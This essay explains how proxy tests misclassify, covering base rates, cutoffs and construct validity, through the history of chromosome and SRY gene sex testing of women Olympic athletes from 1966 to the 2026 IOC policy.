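# Why institutions keep using proxy tests that misclassify, and what this means for tests of dangerous AI capabilities

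## What a proxy test is and how it errs in both directions

A proxy test measures something easy to measure so that an institution can decide about something that is hard to measure. Sports federations have examined chromosomes to decide who may compete as a woman. US government agencies run polygraph examinations to find disloyal employees, and lawmakers have written rules about dangerous AI that depend on how much computing went into training a model. Each test is meant to detect a *target trait*, which in these cases is athletic advantage, disloyalty, or the ability to do something like help build a weapon.

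Institutions settle for proxies because they usually can't measure the target trait when they have to decide. Sometimes the trait depends on a person's intent, as welfare fraud does. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes how the British welfare ministry's fraud-detection algorithm used aproxy, whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Sometimes the trait lies in the future, as when an employer wants to know who would do well if hired. And sometimes measuring the trait properly would cost too much. The same paper describes an algorithm that used healthcare spending as a proxy for health needs and systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients.

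### The two errors and the base rate

Many proxy tests produce a score, and a *cutoff* separates the people or products the test flags from those it passes. The institution stops or restricts those that are flagged. Someone is *wrongly flagged* if the test stops them when the target trait would not justify it (a false positive), and *wrongly passed* if the test lets them through when the trait would justify stopping them (a false negative). In drug approval the target trait is desirable, a real benefit to patients, so a wrongly passed drug is one that reaches the market without enough benefit to justify approval.

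A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the trait whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag. Someone holding a list of flagged names would probably ask how many of the flags are correct, which also depends on the *base rate*, the share of those tested who have the trait.

Write *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *p* for the base rate. Out of *N* people, *pN* have the trait, and the test flags *spN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people lack it, and the test flags (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)*N* of them anyway. Divide the correct flags by all flags and *N* drops out:

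$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Suppose an agency tests 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom have the trait it is looking for, with a test that has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The test correctly flags 40 of the 50 and misses the other 10. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 applicants without the trait. Of the 135 people flagged, only 40, or about 30%, have the trait.

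That is much lower than most people would expect from a test that "catches 80%". Professionals have long made this mistake too. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed in 1955 that their fellow psychologists tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as the chance that a person showing the sign has the condition, which ignores the base rate. In many later experiments with hypothetical cases, people neglected base rates in the same way. In others, people made some use of base rates when the experimenter provided them, but even irrelevant ones swayed their judgment.

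When a trait is rarer, a smaller share of the test's flags are correct. If 5 people in 1,000 have the trait instead of 50, the same test catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 100 others, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. This is the basic difficulty in screening government employees for spies. If 500 in 1,000 have the trait, about 89% of the same test's flags are correct.

In the invented example, the test classifies 895 of the 1,000 applicants correctly, while passing everyone without a test would classify 950 correctly. The agency would therefore do better without the test if the two kinds of error were equally bad, but they rarely are. Compared with passing everyone, the test stops 40 people who should be stopped but wrongly flags 95 others. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the test is worth using if wrongly passing one applicant does more than about 2.4 times as much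 harm as wrongly flagging one (95 divided by 40).

### Moving the cutoff

An agency unhappy with these results can move the cutoff. If a high score means suspicion, lowering the cutoff flags more people and clears no one who was already flagged. Some of the newly flagged people will have the trait and others will not, so the number wrongly passed can only fall and the number wrongly flagged can only rise. Raising the cutoff has the opposite effect. The figures below, invented like the rest, illustrate this for the same 1,000 applicants.

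| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Wrongly passed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 0.8 | 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| Lower cutoff | 0.9 | 0.8 | 45 | 5 | 190 | 19% |
| Higher cutoff | 0.6 | 0.96 | 30 | 20 | 38 | 44% |
| A better test | 0.9 | 0.96 | 45 | 5 | 38 | 54% |

Only the last row has fewer errors of both kinds than the original, and no choice of cutoff on the old test will produce that result. It requires a test that separates the two groups better, or extra information from a second test. When an institution announces that it has made a test "stricter" or "fairer" by moving the cutoff, it has usually exchanged some errors for others. That may well be the right thing to do, but the errors now harm different people.

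### Unstable, imperfect, or about something else

A critic who says that a test does not work may mean quite different things by it.

A proxy test's results may be unstable, so that repeating the test with no relevant change reverses the verdict. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies that found this in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) can shift drastically when someone paraphrases the questions or changes the names in an arithmetic problem. A second criticism is that the results are fairly stable but only loosely correlated with the target trait, as height is with basketball skill. A third is that the test measures a different trait. The British fraud algorithm is open to this third criticism because confused claimants and dishonest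 ones both submit inaccurate claims.

The remedy depends on which of these is true. Repeating an unstable test and averaging the results helps. With a loose proxy, one can add a second test, or choose the cutoff carefully and accept the errors. These remedies do little for a test of the wrong trait, and averaging only makes the wrong answer more precise. Kearns gives an example. When researchers applied the statistical methods that psychologists use on human test scores to a wide range of benchmark results, the "capabilities" they found were often stand-ins for the size of the model, even though combining many flawed mathematics benchmarks should in principle give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one of them.

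When the target trait is hidden, the obvious way to find out whether a test measures it is to check the test against a *criterion*, an independent measure of the trait. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual *validation study*, in which researchers give people the test, obtain the criterion measure for the same people at the same time or later, and compute how closely the two agree. The paper also points out that the criterion may be no better than the test. In its imagined example, a researcher checks a supposed sign of "compulsive rigidity", a patient's habit of counting the dots in a figure, against a psychiatrist's rating. When questioned, the psychiatrist admits that one patient was rather easygoing but had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and that this tipped the rating towards "rigid". Counting dots might be as good a sign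 of rigidity as the behaviour that decided the rating.

For traits like this, where nobody has a fully adequate criterion, Cronbach and Meehl proposed *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a test measures the trait its users say it measures. A construct is an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that researchers postulate in people and assume to show up in their test performance. No one can observe it directly, so the evidence comes from checking the consequences of a theory about it. Suppose that scores on some test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would mind failing more. Suppose X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is,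 at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The last result counts against ambition, so anxiety is the better interpretation.

Ruling out the rival trait is called establishing discriminant validity, and Coston has turned this into a statistical test for predictive algorithms. The evaluator names an outcome that the algorithm should not predict, such as an applicant's race, and one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades. The algorithm passes only if its predictions fit every acceptable outcome better than the forbidden one. In an admissions example, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not race. Coston says that such a failure is inconclusive because the test can miss discriminant validity that exists.

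### Validity belongs to a use

Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Some inferences from a score may hold up while others fail. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, a paper on the theory of testing, extends the point to decisions and adds that more ambitious claims need more support. *Validity for a use* is therefore how well the evidence supports using a test's result for one particular decision.

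In the invented test above, a flag raises the chance that an applicant has the trait from 5% to about 30%. That seems a fine reason to invite someone to an interview, but it is an awful reason to bar someone for life, since about seven in ten of those barred would not have the trait. The test and its error rates are the same in both cases. A similar problem arises when an institution takes a test that worked on a small group of suspects and applies it to its whole staff. The base rate is much lower among the whole staff, so the old evidence no longer supports the new use.

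The interview is a *first-stage filter*, a cheap test that decides only who gets a closer examination. If the closer examination has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it would keep 38 of the 40 flagged applicants who have the trait and about 2 of the 95 who do not. Roughly 95% of the final flags would then be correct, and the agency would have paid for 135 thorough examinations instead of 1,000. Cronbach and Meehl would allow even an unproven test to be used in this way, as a source of suggestions that other evidence must then confirm, but never as the basis for a final decision.

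But a filter can correct only one of the two errors, because the 10 applicants whom the first test wrongly passed never reach the second stage. The filter therefore needs a cutoff that wrongly passes few people, even if it flags many others. The second stage also has to take place. If an institution acts on the flag alone, it is using the test as a verdict, even if it calls the test a filter.

### When an imperfect test is still worth keeping

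An imperfect proxy can easily be the best choice available. It should be judged against what the institution would otherwise do, which might be to pass everybody, stop everybody, trust an official's hunch, or wait years for the target trait to appear. If wrongly passing one applicant does ten times the harm of wrongly flagging one, the invented test prevents 400 units of harm and causes 95. A hunch might do worse, and an applicant would find it harder to contest.

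A list of people whom a test has misclassified does not show that the test should be dropped, because almost any test with a cutoff will produce such a list. A sound validation study is much stronger evidence if it finds that flagged and passed cases have the target trait about equally often, or that the scores follow some other trait. Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to report such a result as a "stop sign" against using the test until it is either reconciled with the theory or abandoned. A rival test that lowers both kinds of error without being too burdensome is also a good reason to switch, even if the old test is valid. A test can also lose its justification while its accuracy stays the same. The trait may become rarer, or a new safeguard may make wrongly passed cases less harmful, so that a cutoff that was once sensible now stops too many people for too little benefit.

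A test can also become less accurate once people have a stake in the score. Goodhart's law, in its original wording, says that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Campbell's law says that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Cronbach and Meehl describe a check from education. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their test scores, the test still measures intellectual functioning, but if only the scores rise, the test is a poor measure of it.

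Evidence of these errors can be hard to get because an institution sees the outcomes of only some cases. An agency that rejects everyone it flags will never learn how the 95 would have turned out. It discovers wrongly passed cases only if the trait eventually shows, perhaps years later.

Even after a clear negative result, a test's defenders can reply that the criterion is at fault, and sometimes they are right. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt, and today nobody would correct a thermometer by touch. They came to trust it over touch because different observers got the same reading, melting points came out nearly constant, and a theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test whenever someone wants to use it in practice. They accept that a developer may privately decide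 the theory is wrong when it disagrees with the test, but warn that "this way lies delusion" unless the developer goes on to do research with a better theory.

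## Chromosome testing of women athletes, 1966 to 1999

From 1968 to 1998 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) required women, but not men, to pass a laboratory test of their sex chromosomes before competing at the Games. *Gender verification of female athletes* (2000), a history by several campaigners against the test, says its official purpose was to exclude both men masquerading as women and women with an "unfair, male-like" physical advantage. Those are different target traits, and the test's defenders and critics often had different ones in mind.

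### From inspection to the microscope

Suspicion of women athletes predates the laboratory tests. In the mid-1930s two successful competitors in women's events, the Czechoslovak runner Zdenek Koubek and the British shot putter Mark Weston, began living as men, and the American official Avery Brundage called for examinations. Heggie (2010) recounts in *Testing sex and gender in sports; reinventing, reimagining and reconstructing histories* that by 1946 the international athletics federation (then the IAAF, now World Athletics) wanted a medical certificate from every woman. It left each country to decide what counted as a woman. In *Hybrids, hermaphrodites, and sex metamorphoses*, Erikainen dates the first rule to 1937 and argues from the IOC's archives that officials worried less about men in disguise than about women whose bodies looked masculine or seemed to be changing sex.

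The Cold War ended the trust in certificates. The Soviet Union joined the Olympics in 1952 with strong, successful women. Schweinbenz and Cronk, in *Femininity Control at the Olympic Games*, describe how Western newspapers mocked Eastern bloc athletes' looks and hinted that some were men. Two of the main targets were the Ukrainian sisters Tamara and Irina Press, who had won five Olympic gold medals between them. They left international sport at about the time testing began, and many people in the West took that as a confession. Blue (1987), in *Are women scared to run faster?*, points out that nobody has ever proved a connection between their departure and the testing.

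In 1966 the IAAF began inspecting women athletes' bodies. At the European Championships in Budapest, three women doctors looked at each athlete's genitals. At that year's Commonwealth Games in Jamaica, the examination was manual, and one athlete compared it to "a grope". The American shot putter Maren Sidler recalled that at the 1967 Pan-American Games in Winnipeg, women lifted their shirts and lowered their pants in front of three doctors behind desks, then waited while the doctors conferred. A small, thin sprinter came out saying she had failed because her breasts were too small.

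The Polish sprinter Ewa Kłobukowska passed the visual inspection at Budapest but failed a chromosome test at Kiev in 1967, where six doctors reported that she had "one chromosome too many" to compete as a woman. The federation banned her. Accounts differ on whether she also failed the visual inspection at Kiev.

The IOC adopted a chromosome test that same year. *An approach to the biological, historical and psychological repercussions of gender verification* (Martínez-Patiño, Mateos-Padorno and colleagues, 2010) says the IOC chose it because it was quick enough for large numbers of athletes, was inexpensive, and did not require anyone to undress. The IOC tried it on one woman in five at the 1968 Winter Games in Grenoble, then used it at the Summer Games in Mexico City later that year. Schweinbenz and Cronk write that all 781 women in Mexico City took the test, but Heggie writes that officials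 chose which women to test by lottery.

### What the Barr body test detects

The test came out of research on fatigue in airmen. In 1949 the Canadian researcher Murray Barr and his student Ewart Bertram were stimulating the nerves of cats to see whether this changed the cells. According to *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation*, they noticed a dark spot in some of the stained cells and eventually realised that only the female cats had it.

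The spot, now called a *Barr body*, is a switched-off X chromosome. Most women have two X chromosomes and most men have an X and a Y. A cell needs only one working X, so if it has two, it packs the spare into a dense lump that takes up stain. A cell therefore has one fewer Barr body than it has X chromosomes. For the sports test, a technician scraped cells from the inside of the athlete's cheek, stained them and looked for Barr bodies under a microscope. By Blue's figures, they show in only 20 to 50 per cent of an ordinary woman's cell nuclei, so the technician had to judge the sample as a whole. Athletes with Barr bodies received a certificate, and those without them faced further examination.

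So the test counts X chromosomes. It does not detect a Y or show how the athlete's body developed. Male development begins in about the sixth week of embryonic life, when a gene called *SRY*, normally on the Y chromosome, starts the growth of testes. The testes make testosterone, and an enzyme converts some of it into a more potent hormone, dihydrotestosterone. These hormones, known as androgens, produce male genitals before birth and male muscle at puberty, but only if the body's cells have a working androgen receptor, the protein through which androgens act.

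In women with *androgen insensitivity syndrome*, a mutation has damaged that receptor. Such a woman has XY chromosomes and internal testes that make testosterone, but in the complete form of the syndrome her cells cannot respond to it. She is born with female genitals, grows up as a girl and develops a woman's body. Her cheek cells have only one X chromosome and therefore no Barr body, so she fails the test, even though her muscles benefit less from testosterone than those of her XX rivals.

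The test could also make the opposite error and pass a man, because some men have two X chromosomes and therefore have Barr bodies. Men with Klinefelter syndrome are XXY. In a few other men, the *SRY* gene has moved onto an X chromosome, so they develop as males without a Y.

| Person tested | Sex chromosomes | Barr body? | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most women | XX | Yes | Pass | None |
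| Most men | XY | No | Flag | None |
| Woman with complete androgen insensitivity | XY | No | Flag | Wrongly flagged |
| Woman with Turner syndrome | Single X | No | Flag | Wrongly flagged |
| Man with Klinefelter syndrome | XXY | Yes | Pass | Wrongly passed |
| Man with *SRY* on an X chromosome | XX | Yes | Pass | Wrongly passed |
| Woman whose adrenal glands make excess androgens | XX | Yes | Pass | Depends on the target trait |

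The second row matters for judging the test fairly. An ordinary man in disguise, the person everyone had in mind, would have had no Barr bodies and would have failed. The men who could have passed have rare conditions, and *The history and current policies on gender testing in elite athletes* (Ljungqvist, Martínez-Patiño and colleagues, 2006) presents this as something that could happen in theory. Martínez-Patiño and colleagues report that some of Kłobukowska's cells were XX and the others XXY. Both kinds have one Barr body, so a test that looked only for Barr bodies should have passed her. The IOC adopted that test just after she was disqualified.

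Laboratories also misread the samples. *Gender verification in competitive sports* (1993), which the Finnish geneticist Albert de la Chapelle wrote with other critics, notes that geneticists stopped using the cheek smear for ordinary diagnosis soon after the IOC adopted it. The people reading athletes' samples were often out of practice, and they produced both false positives and false negatives.

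Ferguson-Smith and Ferris (1991), in *Gender verification in sport*, estimated that one sportswoman in 504 failed the test and that most of these failures were unjust. Male impostors were far rarer. Even if one entrant in 10,000 had been a man in disguise and the test had always caught him, it would have flagged about 20 women for each such man, so only about 5% of its flags would have been correct. The real share may have been zero, since laboratory testing never uncovered a genuine impostor, according to *Gender verification of female Olympic athletes*.

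The test came closest to succeeding in the trial at Grenoble, when the Austrian skier Erika Schinegger was disqualified. Schinegger had grown up as a girl with internal male organs, and later had surgery, lived as a man named Erik and fathered a child. The test had probably detected a real case of male physical advantage, but it had again failed to find a cheat, because Schinegger had deceived nobody.

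### Objections from inside and outside

The first well-known dissenter was Daniel Hanley, the American member of the IOC's own medical committee, who in 1975 called sex testing "an expensive over-reaction to a remote possibility". He objected to the cost of testing and the rarity of what it looked for, and both objections would apply even to a perfectly accurate test. He still held this view in 1986, after he had retired, when he told reporters that if some "kook" wanted to dress as a girl and win a race, the world would not stop.

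De la Chapelle wrote to the IOC in 1982 to object to the test. He said that excluding a woman because of abnormal sex chromatin (the stained material that forms the Barr body) was a "flagrant violation of her rights" and might do her serious psychological harm. Eduardo Hay, the committee's expert on the subject, took most of a year to reply. He conceded that the procedure was "not an absolute safe method" but called it "a practical and economical one". *The End of Compulsory Gender Verification* (Ospina-Betancurt, Vilain and Martinez-Patiño, 2021) quotes his reply from the IOC's archive.

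In 1986 de la Chapelle argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the test measured the wrong thing if its purpose was to exclude men, or women with a masculine advantage in muscle. It excluded XY women who gained nothing from their Y chromosome, and it passed the women most likely to have a muscular advantage, those with hormonal disorders that build muscle and those taking male hormones. He considered chromosomes one of four things that made someone a man or a woman, along with sexual organs, physical characteristics such as musculature, and psychosocial signs such as appearance and behaviour. An editorial in the journal agreed that the screening should stop and said that this would probably have little or no effect on who won championships.

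The weakest step in the critics' argument is the claim that none of the flagged women had an advantage. The claim is very strong for complete androgen insensitivity, because the body cannot respond to testosterone. Ljungqvist and colleagues extend it to "almost complete" insensitivity and to 5-alpha-reductase deficiency, a condition in which XY people lack the enzyme that makes dihydrotestosterone. But people with that deficiency make testosterone, and their receptors can respond to it. Determining whether this helps them in sport requires evidence about performance, and athletics officials later wrote rules on the assumption that it does. The Barr body test, which examines cheek cells, could not settle the question, so this doubt gives the test little support.

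### Maria José Martínez-Patiño

De la Chapelle's letters had no effect for years. In 1987 he told a colleague that he was pessimistic about achieving anything "without a public scandal", though one had already begun in Spain.

Martínez-Patiño, a hurdler, passed the test at the 1983 World Championships in Helsinki and received the certificate that athletes called a "fem card". Two years later she left it at home when she travelled to the World University Games in Kobe, Japan, so she had to take the test again, and she failed. Officials took a blood sample and told her she could not race. The Spanish team doctor advised her to fake an injury, and she watched her event from the stands with a bandaged ankle. She had XY chromosomes and androgen insensitivity. By the test's own standard, the Helsinki result was wrong, and this was discovered only because she had left the card at home.

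The US swimmer Kirsten Wengler also failed the test at Kobe. Officials let her compete, although the same result ended another woman's competition at those Games. Wengler believed they let her swim because she did not look masculine. Another account is that the organisers could not carry out the gynaecological examination that should have come next. Tests that her parents arranged after she returned home showed that the result was false.

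Spanish officials suggested that Martínez-Patiño retire discreetly. She refused, entered the national championships in January 1986 and won. Newspapers reported that the country's best woman hurdler had male chromosomes. Her federation withdrew her scholarship, evicted her from the athletes' residence and erased her records. *Sex testing in women's sport* (Camporesi, Mazzucco and colleagues, 2026) prints a letter to de la Chapelle in which she wrote of "twelve years of hard work for nothing" and said she had also lost her friends and her boyfriend.

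A professor in Madrid had shown Martínez-Patiño de la Chapelle's article. Through de la Chapelle she met Arne Ljungqvist, a Swedish doctor who was a vice-president of the IAAF and a member of the IOC's medical committee. She argued that her condition made her fail the test but gave her no advantage. Heggie stresses that the appeal was narrow and challenged only the use of chromosomes as a proxy for sporting ability, not sex testing in general. In 1986 a court in Valencia ordered the Spanish federation to pay 20 million pesetas for spreading her medical information, and in 1988 the IAAF reinstated her. She had lost years of training, and she missed qualifying for the 1992 Olympics by a tenth of a second.

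### Why the IOC carried on

Much of the scholarship on the test comes from people who fought it, including Ljungqvist, Ferguson-Smith and Martínez-Patiño, who became an academic. The arguments for the test survive mostly in officials' letters and remarks, but they were reasonable when testing began.

The first argument for testing was fairness. The Austrian doctor Ludwig Prokop, who ran the testing in 1968, argued that only "proven women" should enter women's events and that a one-time examination was a small burden to accept for that. A certificate could also protect an athlete from rumours. The cheek smear was more dignified than the realistic alternative in the late 1960s, which was lining up to be physically examined by doctors.

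Athletes shared the aim of the test. *Gender verification in competitive sports*, though critical of the test, says that athletes and the public find the idea of men competing as women outrageous. Martínez-Patiño was not worried about the test before Kobe. But athletes could share the aim without trusting the test. Mary Peters, who captained the British team in 1968, was worried enough to make a plan in case an athlete failed. The team would rush the athlete to an isolation ward and tell the press that she had a contagious disease.

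The tests would have caught no impostors whether they had deterred them all or there had never been any. Defenders could also appeal to the first explanation, and the disappearance of "suspicious" athletes such as the Press sisters seemed to confirm it, but the evidence from before the tests favours the second. The standard example of a male impostor is the German high jumper Dora Ratjen, supposedly a member of the Hitler Youth who bound his genitals for the 1936 Games. Heggie reports that documents released after Ratjen's death in 2008 point to uncertainty about his sex and a medical error, with no sign of a conspiracy.

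Robert Voy, the US Olympic Committee's director of sports medicine, offered a better defence in 1986. The Los Angeles Times, in *Adequacy of Sex Tests on Female Olympians Is Disputed*, quoted him as saying that the test was probably fair if done confidentially and "as long as people understand that it isn't the only test used". He was describing a first-stage filter. The IOC offered a follow-up physical examination that could have restored a flagged woman's eligibility, but most of those affected preferred to "retire", so in practice the first test decided whether they competed. Their choice is understandable, since the examination meant staying at the Games under suspicion while journalists asked why they were not competing.

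These quiet departures also hid the errors. Ospina-Betancurt and colleagues cite an Olympic official's remark that one or two women left quietly at each Games. That fits the estimate of one failure in 504, which would mean one or two among the 781 women at Mexico City. Other women never reached the Games. From 1970 a British sports medicine association offered the test to national governing bodies, and before the 1976 Olympics the rowing federation urged its members to test their athletes at home to avoid embarrassment. Martínez-Patiño and colleagues suspect that hundreds or thousands of girls dropped out or were excluded at lower levels, but the secrecy makes a count impossible.

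The test looked almost flawless in public. Thousands of women took it at the Olympics through the 1970s and into the 1980s, and Heggie found no officially reported failure after 1968. An official who relied on that record would have seen a cheap test that caused no problems. The women who failed could have shown otherwise, but they had strong reasons to keep silent, and before Martínez-Patiño they generally did.

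### The athletics federation stops and the IOC changes the test

In 1990 the IAAF held a workshop with geneticists, psychiatrists, sports officials and women athletes. It concluded that the only purpose of testing was to keep out men masquerading as women. Women with unusual sex chromosomes had no unfair advantage, it said, and anyone who had lived legally and socially as female since childhood should be eligible whatever her chromosomes. The federation gave up laboratory tests in 1991 and all routine screening in 1992, though a competition's medical delegate could still order an examination in a particular case. (Heggie dates the end of its chromosome tests to 1988.)

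Narrowing the purpose to catching ordinary men disguised as women made the decision much easier, because sport already had better ways to do that. Doping control required athletes to urinate in front of an official, who would notice a penis, and modern running kit would also make one hard to hide. Neither check would flag a woman with androgen insensitivity, and neither cost anything extra. The scandal had also hit athletics in particular, and Ljungqvist was there to push for change, although his seat on the IOC's medical committee did not bring about the same change there.

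The IOC kept its policy but changed the test at the 1992 Winter Games in Albertville, introducing one based on the *polymerase chain reaction*, a method that copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Serrat and García de Herreros (1996) describe in *Gender verification in sports by PCR amplification* how they ran it on cheek cells from 2,406 women at the Barcelona Olympics that summer. They first searched for DYZ1, a sequence that repeats along the Y chromosome, and then checked the positive samples for a Y-specific gene, which Camporesi and colleagues identify as *SRY*.

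The DNA test was more modern but checked for nearly the same thing as the Barr body test. It corrected some errors, since an XXY man would now fail and a woman with a single X would now pass. But the most common injustice remained, because a woman with androgen insensitivity has a Y chromosome with a normal *SRY* gene, and the new test flagged her as reliably as it would flag a man. *Olympic Sex* (2024), on the geneticist's blog The DNA Exchange, adds that some athletes passed the Barr body test at one Olympics and failed the DNA test at a later one.

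Norway's government called the tests illegal and unethical and refused to help with them at the 1994 Winter Games in Lillehammer. The IOC responded by requiring the tests in its contract with the organisers of the 1996 Games in Atlanta.

At the Atlanta Olympics, eight women failed the DNA test. This time doctors did examine the women further, and the IOC allowed all eight to compete. The test had identified no one whom the IOC wanted to exclude, and it had put eight athletes through an investigation of their sex just before the Games.

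The scientific argument had hardly changed since de la Chapelle's first letter, so it cannot by itself explain why the IOC gave way when it did. The change came from the IOC's own Athletes' Commission, which recommended following the athletics federation. *Gender verification of female athletes* credits critics who had spent years explaining sexual development to athletes and officials, and says that the executive board came to recognise the medical inconsistencies and the "undue costs". The test had been cheap in 1968 but was expensive by then. In the DNA Exchange's view, social and media pressure counted for more than scientists' opinions, which is plausible given how long the IOC had ignored the scientists.

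In 1999 the IOC's executive board unanimously agreed to suspend genetic testing at the 2000 Games in Sydney. The decision was provisional, but the IOC did not test at the three Games after Sydney either. The international volleyball federation was the last to stop testing, in 2004. Officials could still order a full set of examinations if someone challenged an athlete's sex, as they did in 2009 for the South African runner Caster Semenya.

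## The return of genetic sex testing in 2025 and 2026

The IOC's *Policy on the Protection of the Female (Women's) Category in Olympic Sport* (2026), adopted on 26 March, brings genetic testing back to the Olympics. From the 2028 Games in Los Angeles, every athlete in a women's event must take a test for *SRY*, the gene that normally starts the growth of testes. World Athletics had introduced the same requirement in September 2025. Laboratories look for the gene with much the same technique as the IOC used in the 1990s, but the federations now use the test as a proxy for a different trait and treat a positive result differently.

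### Why testosterone limits gave way to a gene test

When athletics gave up routine screening in 1992, its officials had decided they only needed to keep out men masquerading as women. Cases like Caster Semenya's made that position hard to defend, because she had deceived nobody and some competitors still thought women with high testosterone had an unfair advantage. The federation responded by limiting testosterone for women with certain *differences of sex development* (DSDs), rare genetic conditions in which sex develops atypically. These women had to lower their levels with treatment to enter the restricted events.

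Semenya challenged the limits at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the tribunal in Lausanne that settles sporting disputes, and lost in 2019. According to TRT World's *Is the ‘discriminatory’ ruling against Caster Semenya fair?*, the judges called the rules discriminatory but "necessary, reasonable and proportionate". The UN Human Rights Council had called them "unnecessary, humiliating and harmful".

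Many sports scientists disliked the limits for the opposite reason. Handelsman and Bermon (2025), in *Biology and Management of Male‐Bodied Athletes in Elite Female Sports*, cite an analysis of ten studies in which at least a year of complete testosterone suppression removed only about 15% of men's physical advantages. They also recount that the IOC in 2004 required transgender women to have surgery and a legal change of sex, in 2015 switched to a testosterone limit, and in 2021 told each sport to write its own rules.

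The 2024 Paris Olympics drew attention to the lack of a common rule. Imane Khelif of Algeria and Lin Yu-ting of Taiwan won gold medals in women's boxing, although the sport's international federation had excluded both from its own events. The IOC ran the Olympic tournament itself and went by the sex in an athlete's passport. It maintains that all the boxers met the rules in force.

Politics also played a part, though it is hard to say how large. Kurir's *Francuska ministarka sporta* describes the new policy as an attempt to align the IOC with President Trump's executive order on sport before the Los Angeles Games. The IOC attributes the policy to science and consultation. Its review began in September 2024, before Trump's election, so his order cannot have started it. But the prospect of holding the Games in the United States must have made a permissive rule less attractive.

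Federations also wanted one rule for everyone, and the IOC says they preferred that it lead the policy. It also says that interviews and an athlete survey with over 1,100 responses showed strong support for clear, science-based criteria. The IOC's Athletes' Commission had helped to end genetic sex testing in 1999, and the French sports minister, Marina Ferrari, says that about 60% of French sportswomen oppose it now. The IOC's and Ferrari's claims can both be true, since an athlete can want a clear rule and still object to a genetic test.

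The women's tennis tour adopted the genetic test in July 2026 and dropped its testosterone rule for transgender players. Reuters' *WTA to mandate genetic gender test* (2026) notes that no known transgender women were playing professionally, so the tour was unlikely to be responding to cases among its own players.

### What happens after each result

The athlete gives a cheek swab or a blood sample, and the IOC also accepts saliva. For the 2025 World Championships in Tokyo, World Athletics left the sampling to national federations and contributed up to $100 per test. The athlete normally keeps the result, and only the federation's medical manager may ask to see it.

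An athlete who tests negative is eligible for life, unless officials have reason to think the result was wrong. Nobody then measures her hormones or examines her body.

A positive result excludes an athlete from the women's category while she decides whether to have a further assessment. If she declines, the exclusion stands. She may still enter men's or open events, and in athletics she may compete as a woman at meetings that do not count towards the world rankings. If she agrees to the assessment, doctors analyse her genes and hormones to make a diagnosis. The IOC readmits athletes with complete androgen insensitivity, whose cells cannot respond to testosterone, and those with other rare conditions that prevent testosterone from improving performance.

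World Athletics' exception is narrower and covers only complete androgen insensitivity. It also lets a very small number of athletes with DSDs who were competing under the old rules finish their careers if they keep their testosterone below 2.5 nanomoles per litre.

### Accurate evidence of what?

World Athletics (2025) called the *SRY* gene "a reliable proxy for determining biological sex", and the IOC calls it "highly accurate evidence" of past or future male development. Andrew Sinclair, who discovered *SRY*, objects that the test shows only whether the gene is present, not whether it works, whether testes have formed, whether they make testosterone, or whether the body can use the hormone (quoted by Camporesi and colleagues).

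Sport & Rights Alliance's *Debunking the IOC FAQ* collects related criticisms from genetics societies. The Human Genetics Society of Australasia says the test provides no specific information about "performance enhancement". The European Society of Human Genetics says the result "cannot determine completely" whether someone should compete as a woman. In November 2026, *Medical consensus builds against “sex testing” in sports*, by interACT, an American group that campaigns for intersex young people, added the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics to the list of opponents.

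The European society's statement is compatible with the IOC's policy, which also treats the gene as a screen that cannot decide every case. The Australasian society's statement is also true, but the IOC can reply that it never intended the test to measure performance. In its view, a competition is fair when everyone shares the characteristic that defines the category, such as age, weight or sex. A birth certificate, for example, is the right document for an under-17 race even though it doesn't show how fast a 16-year-old runs.

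That reply would be complete if the policy relied on sex alone. But the IOC readmits women with complete androgen insensitivity because testosterone gives them no advantage. World Athletics also readmits them, even though its rules, as quoted by The DNA Exchange, define anyone with a Y chromosome as a "biological male". The most coherent reading is that both organisations are trying to detect male development driven by testosterone. They use the gene as a proxy for that development and justify excluding people who have undergone it by the advantage it usually brings.

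So three things can come apart: the gene, the development and the advantage.

| Athlete | *SRY* test | Male development | Advantage from testosterone | IOC policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XX woman with unusually high natural testosterone | Negative | No | Possible | Eligible |
| XY woman whose *SRY* gene is missing | Negative | No | No | Eligible |
| XY woman whose *SRY* gene does not work | Positive | No | No | Eligible after diagnosis |
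| Woman with complete androgen insensitivity | Positive | No | No | Eligible after diagnosis |
| Woman with partial androgen insensitivity | Positive | Partial | Varies | Ineligible if she benefits from testosterone |
| Woman with 5-alpha-reductase deficiency | Positive | Yes, at puberty | Likely, of uncertain size | Ineligible |
| Transgender woman who blocked male puberty | Positive | Before birth only | Disputed | Ineligible |
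| Transgender woman after male puberty | Positive | Yes | Yes | Ineligible |

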